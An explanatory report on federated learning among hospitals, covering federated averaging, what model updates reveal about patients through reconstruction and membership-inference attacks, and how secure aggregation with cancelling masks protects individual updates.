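# Federated learning among hospitals: secure aggregation, trust boundaries and the cost of deployment

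## How hospitals train one model without pooling their records

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by several parties, without copying the data into one place. Each party trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a server, which combines them into a new version of the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the method at Google, with mobile phones in mind, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Medical researchers have since used it to predict the course of COVID-19, to classify chest X-rays and to mark out structures in scans.

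A model here is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Neural networks often have millions of them. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the formula's outputs fit cases with known answers.

### Why the records stay in separate institutions

A good medical model usually needs more patients than one institution sees. The United States had over 2 million new cancer cases in 2025, but California, the state with the most, had only about a tenth of them (Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues, *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, 2026). For a rare disease, there may be no single hospital with enough patients to train an accurate model.

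The traditional approach is to copy everyone's records into one central database. Ellrott and colleagues write that this often fails because the storage and computing costs fall in one place, the partners have to negotiate many data-sharing agreements, and the database becomes a single point of failure for security. When records stay behind a hospital's own firewall, they remain under that hospital's policies, and the hospital can still decide whether to take part in a given project. Governments are interested in federated learning for similar reasons. *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning* (2026) reports that the European Health Data Space, an EU initiative for exchanging health data across borders, is testing a federated model.

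Pooling still has advantages where the law and the partners allow it. If each hospital has seen a complication once or twice, nobody in a federation can study all those cases together. Differences in how hospitals measure and record things are also harder to find when no one can look at all the data. Ellrott and colleagues add that federated learning shifts risk and accountability rather than removing them.

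Most researchers use the definition in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019). Several entities train a model together under a central server or service provider, each keeps its raw data, and they exchange only "focused updates intended for immediate aggregation". Google has since proposed a looser definition, in *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), based on participants' control over their data, wherever the computing happens. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newest keyboard system, in which phones encrypt training data before uploading it, and only programs on a public list can process it, inside protected server hardware. The older arrangement remains typical among hospitals, and the 2026 scoping review *Safeguarding biomedical AI*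 describes a workflow in which each institution trains locally and sends updates to a server.

Federated learning differs from federated analysis, in which each hospital runs an analysis once, such as a count of strokes by age group, and someone combines the results. Federated learning needs repeated exchanges because each new version of the model is the starting point for the next.

### One round of federated averaging

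The standard algorithm is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues proposed in the same paper as the method itself. It proceeds in rounds. One round among hospitals runs as follows:

1. The server sends the current weights, $w_t$, to every hospital in the round, along with the training program.
2. Each hospital divides its records into small batches. For each batch its computer calculates the gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives how fast the model's error rises as that weight rises. The computer then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error.
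3. After one or more passes through its records, hospital $k$ returns its changed weights, $w_{t+1}^k$, and the number of patients it used, $n_k$.
4. The server takes the weighted mean of the returned weights. The result is the new shared model, and the next round begins.

With $K$ hospitals and $n$ patients in total, the weighted mean is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

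Take three hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 patients. After local training, one particular weight in the model stands at 0.2 in the first hospital, 0.4 in the second and 0.5 in the third. The hospitals hold 10%, 30% and 60% of the patients, so the new shared value is

$$0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.44$$

A plain mean would give 0.37. The weighting makes each patient count equally, whichever hospital treated them, so training has the same goal as it would on pooled records, which is to minimize the average error over all 10,000 patients. The server repeats this sum for every weight in the model.

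Every round begins by sending all sites the same model, because averaging networks that started from different weights may not produce a working one. Separately trained neural networks can behave similarly even when their weights are quite different. McMahan and colleagues tested averaging on pairs of networks that recognise handwritten digits, training each network on its own 600 examples. The average performed badly when the two networks started from different random weights, but when they started from the same random weights, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either network alone.

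The system's designers choose how much each hospital trains its model before reporting back. With batches of 50 patients and one pass through the records, the three hospitals take 20, 60 and 120 steps between reports. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication with local training than with reporting after every step. However, each hospital's model drifts towards its own patients between averages, and federated averaging works less well when patients differ greatly between hospitals.

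### Sending gradients and sending weights

A site can send the result of its training as either a gradient or changed weights. This report often calls both "model updates", and the two are equivalent for a single training step.

 The literature calls both a model update. McMahan and colleagues showed the equivalence algebraically, and the three hospitals can illustrate it.

Suppose the shared weight stood at 0.3 when the round began, and the learning rate, the factor that sets the size of each step, was 0.1. The first hospital moved from 0.3 to 0.2 in one step, so its gradient was 1, because 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.2. By the same arithmetic the other two gradients were −1 and −2. If the hospitals send these gradients, the server computes their weighted mean,

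$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) + 0.6 \times (-2) = -1.4$$

and takes the step itself: 0.3 − 0.1 × (−1.4) = 0.44. That matches the average of the weights. If each hospital uses all its records for that one step, it also matches a step of training on the pooled records.

Whoever runs the server has the starting weights and can subtract them from the weights a hospital returns. If the hospital took one training step at a known learning rate, this subtraction yields the exact gradient. If it took several, the subtraction yields only the total of those steps, each with a gradient from a slightly different version of the model. Sending weights after several steps saves communication, but the server can still compute the hospital's update, which can reveal details about its patients.

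### Hospitals and phones

Researchers call training cross-silo when it involves a small number of organisations, and cross-device when it involves large numbers of phones or other devices. The arithmetic is the same in both, but the participants differ in ways that affect protocol design. The table gives typical values from Avent and colleagues.

| | Cross-silo, such as hospitals | Cross-device, such as phones |
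|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 2 to 100 | Up to 10 billion |
| Reliability | Almost always available, few failures | 5% or more of the devices in a round drop out |
| Computing power | Institutional servers or cloud machines | Phones, usually while idle and charging |
| Identity | Known organisations that can sign contracts | Devices that the server cannot address individually |
| Participation | The same sites can join every round | Most devices join once per training task |

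Cross-silo training has no firm upper limit on the number of participating organisations. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) puts the number as low as two, but more often in the dozens or hundreds.

A stable list of members simplifies the protocol. The coordinator can invite every hospital by name in every round, whereas a server training a model on phones has to draw a new sample of available devices each time. Hospitals can also keep information, including cryptographic keys, from one round to the next.

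Hospitals drop out of a training round less often than phones do, but each dropout does more damage. A phone system that needs 1,000 reports and expects 5% of devices to fail can start with 1,053, but a federation has no spare hospitals. If the largest of the three hospitals above misses the round, the average over the other two is 0.35 instead of 0.44, and the round leaves out 60% of the patients. It may be better to wait for that hospital or repeat the round.

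Hospitals have stronger computers and connections than phones, so they can use larger models and heavier cryptography. Avent and colleagues note that many specialised protocols for computing on private inputs suit the cross-silo setting but need too much communication for phones. Saving bandwidth was the main concern of the original phone research, but it matters less for hospitals. Kuo, Yadav and Smith interviewed 21 people with experience of cross-silo projects for *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), and few of them named communication efficiency as a major challenge.

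A hospital is a legal entity that can prove who it is, and a contract can set penalties if it misbehaves. But the coordinator of a hospital federation cannot simply push an update to every member, because each hospital has its own software versions, approval procedures and ways of labelling data. A phone company, by contrast, often controls the app, the operating system and the server together.

### Horizontally and vertically divided data

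Data are horizontally divided when the sites hold the same kinds of information about different patients, such as when two hospitals each record age, blood pressure and diagnosis for their own patients. They are vertically divided when the sites hold different kinds of information about the same patients. For example, a hospital may have the scans and a separate laboratory the genetic results.

Vertically divided data requires a different kind of training. The parties first match the records that belong to the same person. Each party holds only some of the model's input variables, so they exchange intermediate results of the calculation, and there may be no central server. Federated averaging requires every site to train the same model on the same input variables, which is possible when data is divided horizontally. The hospital federations examined from here on are horizontal.

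Even horizontally divided data rarely match at the start. A participant from finance told Kuo and colleagues that one organisation will call a field "address" and another will call it "location". Hospitals have the same problem with units, diagnosis codes and scanner settings, and someone has to reconcile these differences before the first training round.

### The parties and what each can see

A federation has five roles. In plain federated averaging, without any added protection, they give access to the following:

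| Party | Task | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Holds records and trains locally | Its own records and updates, and the shared model in each round |
| Coordinator | Admits sites, sets the rules and starts training | The membership, settings and reported results |
| Aggregator | Combines the updates | Every site's update and patient count in each round, and the shared model |
| Platform operator | Runs hosted software for accounts, jobs and monitoring | Accounts, job times and logs |
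| Recipient of the final model | Uses the result | The final weights, or only the predictions if someone else hosts the model |

One organisation often fills several roles and can then see everything available to any of them. In every deployment that Kuo and colleagues heard about, a single trusted entity coordinated the work, from contracts to combining the updates. This was usually the participant that led the consortium, though platform companies sometimes shared the work. The 2026 paper *Federated learning frameworks* notes that the aggregator can run on an independent machine or at one of the sites. If it runs at the leading hospital, staff there may be able to read every partner's updates. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that gives the aggregator only the sum of the updates, is meant to prevent this.

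One example is the Cancer AI Alliance, whose founding members are four American cancer centres: Fred Hutch, Dana-Farber, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Joins Cancer AI Alliance* (2024), Fred Hutch is the coordinating centre, models travel to each centre's data, and the alliance then aggregates the results. Dana-Farber says that technology companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, supply money and technical support. Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer AI Alliance debuts cancer research platform* reported that eight projects were under way with data from more than 1 million patients when the platform launched in October 2025. The promise that no raw data leave a centre covers the patient records but not the model updates. Who can read the updates depends on who runs the aggregator and what protection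 is in place.

A hospital that considers joining such a federation has three questions to settle:

- Who can learn something about its patients, from an update, from the combined model or from the finished one?
- Who must trust whom, when each hospital has to accept software, accounts and instructions from outside?
- What does taking part cost in money, staff time and model accuracy, and does the hospital gain enough to justify it?

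## What a model update reveals about patients

A common argument for federated learning is that patient records never leave the hospital, and therefore patients' privacy is kept. The argument depends on three premises:

1. The records stay inside the hospital.
2. Nobody outside can learn about individual patients from what the hospital sends instead.
3. If something about a patient does get out, it carries no name, so nobody can connect it with a person.

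Data locality, confidentiality and anonymity are different properties. Data locality means that the records stay on the hospital's own systems. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can learn what the records contain. Anonymity means that nobody can link a piece of information to the person it describes. Federated learning provides locality by design, but it does not guarantee confidentiality or anonymity. A doctor who reads a chart aloud over the telephone discloses its contents even though the chart stays in the building. A retinal scan can identify a patient by the pattern of blood vessels even after the name is removed.

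The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection, IMY, examined the argument in a pilot in autumn 2022. Two healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, wanted to jointly train a model to predict which heart failure patients would be readmitted within 30 days. IMY concluded that either provider could, "albeit cumbersome", extract personal data from the other's model by deliberately attacking it. Combining the models would therefore count as disclosing personal data, although IMY said other forms of federated learning might be judged differently. According to IMY's *Decentraliserad AI inom hälso- och sjukvården* (2023), the pilot used no real personal data, so the conclusion rests on what attacks could do in principle. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, report that the project went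 no further as a result. They add that Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to the technology, provided someone assesses the specific risks.

### Why an update depends on the data

Every gradient depends on the records of the patients in the batch. In the simplest kind of layer, anyone who has the gradient for a single patient can calculate that patient's record by division.

A linear layer multiplies each input $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$, adds up the results and adds a constant $b$, called the bias:

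$$z = \sum_j w_j x_j + b$$

Let $L$ be the model's error and $\delta$ the rate at which $L$ rises as $z$ rises. By the chain rule, the gradients for the weights and the bias are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \delta\, x_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \delta$$

The weight gradient is the input multiplied by the bias gradient. Unless $\delta$ is zero, dividing one by the other gives the input.

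Suppose a hospital trains on one patient, aged 70, with a systolic blood pressure of 150 and a heart rate of 80, and suppose $\delta$ is 0.5. The hospital sends the server three weight gradients, 35, 75 and 40, and a bias gradient of 0.5. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient gives 70, 150 and 80, so the server can recover the patient's whole record.

### What batches and repeated steps change

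Hospitals normally train on batches, and the gradient for a batch is the average over its patients. If a second patient, aged 40 and with a $\delta$ of −0.3, joins the first in a batch, the gradient for the age weight becomes (35 − 12) / 2 = 11.5, and the bias gradient becomes (0.5 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.1. Dividing the age gradient by the bias gradient now gives 115, which is neither patient's age.

Averaging mixes the patients' records, but a unit's gradient sometimes depends on only one of them. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. When a unit outputs zero for a patient, that patient adds nothing to the unit's gradient. If only one patient in a batch of 50 activates a unit, dividing the unit's weight gradient by its bias gradient returns that patient's input exactly. A layer may also have hundreds of units, each giving a different mixture of the same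 patients, so the update can narrow down what the records could contain even when no unit isolates one patient.

When a hospital takes several local steps before sending an update, the protection for each record comes from the number of different patients the steps cover. After one pass through 1,000 patients, the update mixes all 1,000 records. Repeating steps on the same patient does not by itself hide the record. After five ordinary gradient steps, the changes in the first layer's weights and bias are both sums over the five steps, and their ratio is still the patient's input. The server sees only the total of the steps, which makes it harder to work backwards through the deeper layers, but Valadi and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered data from updates covering several passes.

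Networks for medical images usually begin with layers that apply the same small set of weights across the whole picture, so an attacker cannot recover the image by simple division. Zhu and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker could instead use gradient inversion, which searches for an image whose gradient matches the one the site sent. The search may fail because many different images produce nearly the same gradient, or because it never reaches the right one.

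### Three things an attacker can learn

Researchers distinguish attacks by what the attacker learns. All three attacks below assume the attacker can read the model and one site's update.

| Attack | What else the attacker needs | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Often nothing, though similar public data help | The contents of a training record, such as a scan or part of a report |
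| Membership inference | A candidate record | Whether the site trained on that record |
| Property inference | Usually examples with and without the property | A trait of the site's patients that the model was not built to predict |

*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) defines membership inference as determining whether a specific data point was in a client's training dataset. Membership can be sensitive even if the attacker learns no new pixels or laboratory values. For example, an attacker who confirmed that someone was in the training data for the Swedish readmission model would learn that the person was a heart failure patient.

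The survey *Federated Learning in Edge Computing* cites work on property inference by Melis and colleagues, who found that shared updates can expose traits such as gender or location. In a hospital federation, an attacker might learn something about a site's patient population without identifying any patient. For eye images, *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence* recommends treating disease labels, the institution an image came from and biometric patterns as separate categories. A defence that blurs a picture may leave the diagnosis or the institution detectable.

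### The APPFLx inversion experiment

In *Enabling end-to-end secure federated learning in biomedical research on heterogeneous computing environments*, Hoang, Fuhrman and colleagues used APPFLx, a platform for federated learning across research institutions, to train a COVID-19 detector on chest radiographs. They then tested whether someone who could read a site's gradients could recover the images. The model was ResNet18, a widely used 18-layer image network, pretrained on ordinary photographs. The attack used images of 224 by 224 pixels from a public dataset.

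The baseline was the easiest case for the attacker. Training lasted one round on one image, with a batch size of one, so the gradient held information about a single radiograph. In the working federation described in the same article, the two sites trained on 9,867 and 26,047 images.

Gradients tend to shrink as a model learns, so later updates should carry less information about individual images. Hoang and colleagues then tested this by attacking the model after light training on 20 images and after longer training on 150. They also tried batches of 10 and 50. The reconstructions were worse than the baseline in all four cases, but the leakage remained "remarkable" after both amounts of training, and the images from both batch sizes were still recognisable. The article is a little inconsistent about the size of the effect. The figure caption describes batch size and training as having "little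 effect", while the main text says that they can reduce reconstruction quality to some extent.

Noise had a much larger effect. The researchers returned to the baseline, limited the size of the gradient and added random noise from a Laplace distribution. They set the amount of noise with epsilon, the differential privacy parameter that limits how much one record can change what a site releases; a smaller epsilon means more noise. At an epsilon of 0.1 the reconstruction was much worse than without noise, and at 0.05 and 0.01 it was no longer recognisable as a chest radiograph.

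The experiment shows that an unprotected gradient can contain a usable picture, even with 50 images in the batch. It does not measure how likely this is in a real federation. For each set-up, the researchers had to try many combinations of starting image and attack settings to get clear results. One starting image was an average of other radiographs. Chest radiographs also resemble one another, so a reconstruction can be recognisable as a chest without revealing whose it is.

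Hoang and colleagues showed that one kind of attack failed at certain noise levels, which does not establish their conclusion that differential privacy eliminates the chance of leakage. They also measured the quality of the images rather than the accuracy of a model trained with that much noise.

### When reconstruction works and when it fails

Later studies reach conflicting conclusions about whether reconstruction is a practical threat. Fan, Wang and colleagues write in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* that the privacy of federated learning is actively debated and that some researchers find no substantial risk in practice. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the model, what the attacker already knows and what the server is allowed to do.

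The most reassuring results come from Valadi and colleagues, most of whom work at Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that develops federated learning software. They assumed a semi-honest server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the updates. They gave it favourable conditions, including the correct label and, in nearly all tests, a batch of only one image. Of five modern image classifiers in their standard form, only Swin-T leaked a partly recognisable picture. With a second image in the batch, that reconstruction was almost entirely noise. Three networks that locate objects in pictures also resisted the attack when trained in the usual way.

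How a model normalises its data strongly affected whether images could be recovered. Many networks rescale their intermediate values with a step called batch normalisation. In training mode, this step uses the mean and spread of the current batch. In inference mode, which is meant for making predictions, it uses fixed values stored earlier. Valadi and colleagues could recover meaningful images from the standard ResNet18 only in inference mode. A variant that normalises before each main calculation, instead of after it, leaked even in training mode. These differences may help explain the APPFLx result, but Hoang and colleagues, who cite the standard ResNet18 design, do not specify which mode they used during the attack.

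Hospitals cannot assume that the reassuring results apply to their own models. Valadi and colleagues tested only one target image in each setting, and they warn that the configurations they found vulnerable resemble common medical set-ups, such as small networks, low-resolution images and designs that normalise first. The Swedish readmission project used tables of patient data, which their study did not test.

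In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) also reconstructed little when they attacked a federation of four centres training a model to turn brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans. Even with the batch size reduced to one to help the attacker, they recovered only the rough outline of the anatomy. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical images, reconstructions in the reference cases averaged 0.16. The researchers credit batch normalisation, among other factors. But they used the original 2019 method, and newer attacks that draw on knowledge of what medical images look like may do better.

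Nielsen, Wilms and Forkert (2025), in *A novel gradient inversion attack framework to investigate privacy vulnerabilities*, tested that kind of attack on models that predict age from retinal photographs. They used public images to improve their reconstructions. Across three network designs, they could identify over 92% of the people in the training set from the reconstructed blood vessels alone. Substantial information remained even when they applied differential privacy, which is further reason to doubt that noise eliminates leakage at every setting. To put a name to a vessel pattern, an outsider would need a named image of the same eye, which eye clinics and other hospitals may have.

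A server that alters the model can recover much more than one that only reads updates. Parampottupadam, Martínez Mora and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*, simulated six sites training a small language model on radiology reports and discharge summaries. Their server added a layer that separates the contributions of different pieces of text, so that the division described above works even for a batch. It recovered between 27% and 75% of the 32-token text sequences exactly (a token is a word or part of a word). On the discharge summaries, accuracy fell from 65–70% with batches of 64 sequences to 27–29% with batches of 256.

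Parampottupadam and colleagues present these figures as a worst case, in which the sites had no protection and did not check the model they received. The extra layer increased the number of weights by about 1.4%, a change that a hospital could detect by comparing the model with a published version. The reports came from de-identified public collections, and the attack recovered clinical content rather than names or other direct identifiers.

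*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on tabular data that certifies which of its reconstructed records are correct. The certification matters because an attacker cannot tell by looking whether a reconstructed row is right, which might make tables seem safer than images. The attack uses the way ReLU units switch on and off to separate the records in a batch. On standard tabular datasets, it recovered exact records, including the value that the model was learning to predict, even with large batches. It takes several rounds of queries, so it requires more from the attacker than reading a single update. For a hospital that trains on laboratory values or diagnosis codes, it is more relevant than the failed attacks on photographs.

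### Membership inference from one site's update

Membership inference can succeed where reconstruction fails. Raggio and colleagues tried both attacks on the same brain-scan federation. Reconstruction produced only outlines, but membership inference was nearly perfect. The attacker was the server, which could read each centre's update before combining it with the others.

The membership attack works because a record pulls the weights in a particular direction during training. For each candidate pair of MRI and CT scans, the server calculates the gradient the pair would produce and measures how closely it aligns with each centre's update. A pair that aligns unusually well with one centre's update was probably in that centre's training data.

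Raggio and colleagues measured the attack's success by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. The attack scored between 0.92 and 0.99 across the four centres, using updates from the final round of training. Each update covered a full pass through a centre's training data in batches of eight image slices, so the attack worked under the federation's normal training conditions.

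The attacker needs the candidate's original scans, which rules out most outsiders but not another hospital that has treated the same patient. If that hospital also runs the aggregator, its staff could have both the scans and the updates. Membership attacks work best when a model has fitted its training cases too closely, and the four centres had only 14 to 29 patients each. Larger hospitals may therefore leak less, although the study did not test this.

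Sites can still leak patient information when they share summary statistics instead of gradients. *FPLIER* (2026) describes a biomedical method in which sites share statistics about how their variables vary together. This prevents gradient inversion, but the statistics can still reveal whether a patient's record was in the dataset. Each site can therefore simulate a membership attack on its own data after training. If the model proves too sensitive to that data, the site can block the model's release and leave the consortium.

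## Secure aggregation with cancelling masks

An attacker can reconstruct a record or test for membership from one hospital's update only by reading that update separately from the others. Federated averaging does not require anyone to read the updates separately. Each hospital can multiply its weights by its number of patients, and the server can then calculate the weighted mean from the sum of these products and the total number of patients. For the three hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 patients, the products are 200, 1,200 and 3,000. Their sum, 4,400, divided by 10,000 patients, gives the same 0.44 as before.

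Secure aggregation gives the server these totals without revealing the individual updates. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues designed the standard protocol at Google for mobile phones and described it in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017). Each participant adds random numbers, called masks, to its update, and the masks cancel when the server adds the updates together. Homomorphic encryption and trusted hardware can also protect aggregation.

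### What the server learns

Suppose $n$ sites begin a round and agree on a threshold $t$, the smallest number that must finish. Let $x_u$ be the update of site $u$, and $U$ the set of sites whose masked updates arrive in time. If at least $t$ sites complete the protocol, the server learns which sites are in $U$ and the sum

$$z = \sum_{u \in U} x_u$$

The server learns nothing about any one site's update beyond what the sum of the updates implies. If too few sites remain, the round stops and the server learns nothing about the updates.

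Some sites may collude with the server by giving it everything they know. If fewer than $t$ sites do so and everyone follows the protocol, the colluding group learns only its own updates and the sum of the updates from the other sites in $U$. Any protocol that reveals the total also reveals this sum, because the colluding sites can subtract their own updates from the total. In a federation of three, two colluding hospitals could therefore work out the third one's update.

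Bonawitz and colleagues prove the guarantee by showing that a program given only the permitted sum could produce messages that look just like those of a real round. The messages therefore contain nothing useful beyond the sum. The proof assumes that nobody has enough computing power to break the underlying cryptography.

### From model weights to whole numbers

The masks rely on modular arithmetic, in which whole numbers return to zero when they reach a limit $M$, called the modulus. Modulo 100, for example, 85 + 53 gives 38 instead of 138. Model weights are fractions and can be negative, so each site first converts its update to whole numbers. It limits every value to an agreed range, divides the range into equal, numbered steps and replaces each value with the number of the nearest step.

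Suppose the range runs from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Then −1 becomes 0, zero becomes 10 and 1 becomes 20. Three hospitals with values 0.2, −0.3 and 1.0 hold the whole numbers 12, 7 and 20, which add up to 39. To convert the total back, the server subtracts 10 for each hospital and multiplies the remaining 9 by 0.1, which gives 0.9, the sum of the original values.

The modulus must be larger than any possible total. The total for three hospitals is at most 60 here, so a modulus of 100 is enough. With six hospitals the total could reach 120, and the server would read 105 as 5. The conversion loses a little precision because it rounds every value and clips those outside the range. The masks don't reduce precision further, since they cancel exactly.

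### Three hospitals and three masks

Each pair of hospitals agrees on a mask, a random number from 0 to 99 that the server does not know. One hospital in the pair adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it. In this example, the mask is 31 for hospitals 1 and 2, 58 for hospitals 1 and 3, and 9 for hospitals 2 and 3.

| Hospital | Value | Calculation | Upload, modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
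| 1 | 12 | 12 + 31 + 58 = 101 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 − 31 + 9 = −15 | 85 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 − 58 − 9 = −47 | 53 |

The server adds 1, 85 and 53 to get 139, which is 39 modulo 100. This is the correct total because each mask is added once and subtracted once.

The separate uploads do not help the server work out each hospital's value. If the hospitals had held 20, 7 and 12, with masks of 22, 59 and 0, they would have uploaded the same three numbers. Any three values that add up to 39 fit the uploads equally well. In a real update, the hospitals use a different mask for every weight in the model.

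### Missing and late uploads

Suppose that hospital 3 loses its connection after agreeing on its masks but before uploading. The server has 1 + 85 = 86, although the two remaining values add up to 19. The difference is 58 + 9 = 67, the sum of the masks that hospital 3's upload would have cancelled. If the server can learn this total, it can subtract it from 86 to get 19.

The server could ask hospitals 1 and 2 for the masks they shared with hospital 3, but if one of them dropped out before answering, the server would need a second recovery, and possibly a third. To avoid this, the 2017 protocol has every site give the others a backup of its secrets in advance. Any $t$ sites can then provide what the server needs, even if the rest have dropped out.

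Recovery creates a new risk if hospital 3 was only slow. Its upload of 53 arrives after the server has learned the leftover, 67. The server adds the two and gets 120, which reduces to 20, hospital 3's value. A network delay alone can cause this, and a dishonest server could cause it at will by falsely claiming that a hospital had dropped out.

Each hospital therefore also adds a self-mask, a random number that it does not share with any one partner. If the self-masks are 44, 73 and 16, the uploads become 45, 58 and 69. If all three arrive, the server obtains the self-masks and subtracts them: 45 + 58 + 69 − 133 = 39. If hospital 3 is missing, the server subtracts the leftover 67 and the other two self-masks: 103 − 67 − 117 = −81, which is 19 modulo 100. If the upload of 69 then arrives late, the server can remove its pairwise masks but is left with 36, which is 20 plus hospital 3's unknown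 self-mask.

This works only if the server never gets both kinds of mask for the same hospital. The other hospitals help the server recover a hospital's self-mask if that hospital finished, or its pairwise masks if it dropped out.

### The protocol in order

The server passes on all messages, so the hospitals do not need direct connections to one another. The steps are as follows:

1. **Key agreement.** Each site generates two pairs of keys, one for masks and one for encrypting messages to other sites. Each pair has a private key, which the site keeps, and a public key, which the server forwards to everyone. Two sites can then calculate the same secret, each from its own private key and the other's public key.
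2. **Pairwise masks.** Each pair of sites uses its shared secret as the seed of a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short seed into a long list of random-looking numbers. Both sites get the same list, with one mask for each weight.
3. **Self-masks.** Each site picks a random seed of its own and expands it in the same way.
4. **Secret sharing.** Each site splits its self-mask seed and its private mask key into pieces called shares. It encrypts one share of each for every other site, and the server delivers them.
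5. **Masked upload.** Each site adds its masks to its converted update and uploads the result.
6. **Recovery.** The server announces which sites uploaded in time. The remaining sites send it their shares of the self-mask seeds of those sites and of the private mask keys of any site that dropped out. With $t$ shares of a secret, the server can rebuild the secret, regenerate the masks and subtract them.

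The first step uses Diffie–Hellman key agreement. In a toy version, everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23. A site with private key 3 calculates $5^3 = 125$, divides by 23 and publishes the remainder, 10. A site with private key 7 does the same with $5^7$ and publishes 17. The first site then calculates $17^3$ and the second $10^7$, and both get a remainder of 14 after dividing by 23. The server sees only 10 and 17. It could find the private keys by trial with numbers this small, but not with keys of realistic size.

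The fourth step uses a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the threshold is 2 and hospital 3 wants to share the number 16. The hospital draws a straight line that starts at a height of 16 and rises by a random amount per step, say 25. The shares are the line's heights after one, two and three steps, which are 41, 66 and 91. Any two shares determine the line and therefore its starting height. A single share is compatible with every possible starting height, so it reveals nothing about the number. For a higher threshold $t$, the hospital uses a curve that takes $t$ points to determine. The real calculation is modulo a large prime number.

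In the notation of Bonawitz and colleagues, $b_u$ is the self-mask seed of site $u$, $s_{u,v}$ is the secret it shares with site $v$, and PRG is the pseudorandom generator. Site $u$ uploads

$$y_u = x_u + \text{PRG}(b_u) + \sum_{v > u} \text{PRG}(s_{u,v}) - \sum_{v < u} \text{PRG}(s_{v,u}) \pmod M$$

After a site drops out, the server has that site's private mask key and could remove its pairwise masks in any later round that used the same key. The sites therefore generate new keys and new shares for every round.

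### Servers that break the rules

The protocol described so far assumes a semi-honest server. A malicious server may also send false messages, withhold real ones or invent participants. A hospital that worries only about curiosity among the staff running the aggregator may accept the semi-honest version, but one that thinks someone could take control of the server needs further checks.

The hospitals must first verify that the public keys belong to real partners. Otherwise, a malicious server could show one hospital a list of invented partners, collect all the shares it sends them and remove the hospital's masks. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this with a public-key infrastructure, in which a trusted party confirms who owns each signing key. This is hard to arrange for phones, but hospitals can exchange signing keys when they join.

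The sites also have to agree on who finished. A malicious server could tell some sites that hospital 3 had uploaded and tell others that it had dropped out, to collect both kinds of share. In an additional consistency check, each site signs the list of finishers it received, and no site releases any shares until it has seen at least $t$ valid signatures on its own list. With ten sites and a threshold of 6, the server would need 12 signatures to get two different lists approved, which it cannot get because honest sites sign only once.

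Colluding sites can sign twice, so the threshold must be higher. If three of the ten sites collude with the server, they can provide up to six signatures and the honest sites seven. The total of 13 is less than the 14 that a threshold of 7 would require. In general, the threshold must be above half the sites if a malicious server acts alone, and above two thirds if up to a third of the sites may be helping it. Raising the threshold from 6 to 7 reduces the number of the ten sites that can drop out of a round from four to three.

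The consistency check lowers the required thresholds. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) described an earlier version without the check, which needed a threshold of two thirds against a server that lied about dropouts, and four fifths if the server could also read the memory of some participants.

These checks keep the updates confidential, but they do not guarantee a correct result. A malicious server can still publish a wrong total, and a malicious site can upload extreme values that the server cannot inspect because they are masked. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) extends secure aggregation so that the server can check that a hidden update stays within set limits.

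### How costs grow with the number of sites

In the 2017 protocol, each pair of sites shares a mask. Ten sites form 45 pairs, 70 form 2,415 and 1,000 form nearly half a million. Each site's work grows in proportion to the number of sites, and the server's work can grow with the square of that number.

Most of the server's work comes from dropouts. The server regenerates one list of masks for each site that finishes, but for each site that drops out it regenerates one list per surviving partner. Bonawitz and colleagues measured this with 500 participants and 100,000 weights. The server needed 2 seconds of computing when everyone finished, 62 seconds when 10% dropped out, and 143 seconds when 30% did, which required regenerating 52,850 lists. If one of ten hospitals drops out, the server regenerates 18 lists.

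Timings also depend heavily on the software. In *AHSecAgg and TSKG*, Zhang, Liao and Zhou (2023) wrote their own version of the protocol in Python. With 500 users and 30% dropouts, their server took 9,422 seconds, although the updates were only half as long.

Secure aggregation adds little traffic for a hospital federation. A formula from Bonawitz and colleagues puts the total at about 1.25 times the traffic of unprotected uploads for ten sites, a million weights and 16-bit values. Almost all of the increase is because the sum of ten 16-bit numbers can need 20 bits. The keys and shares add about 0.1 per cent.

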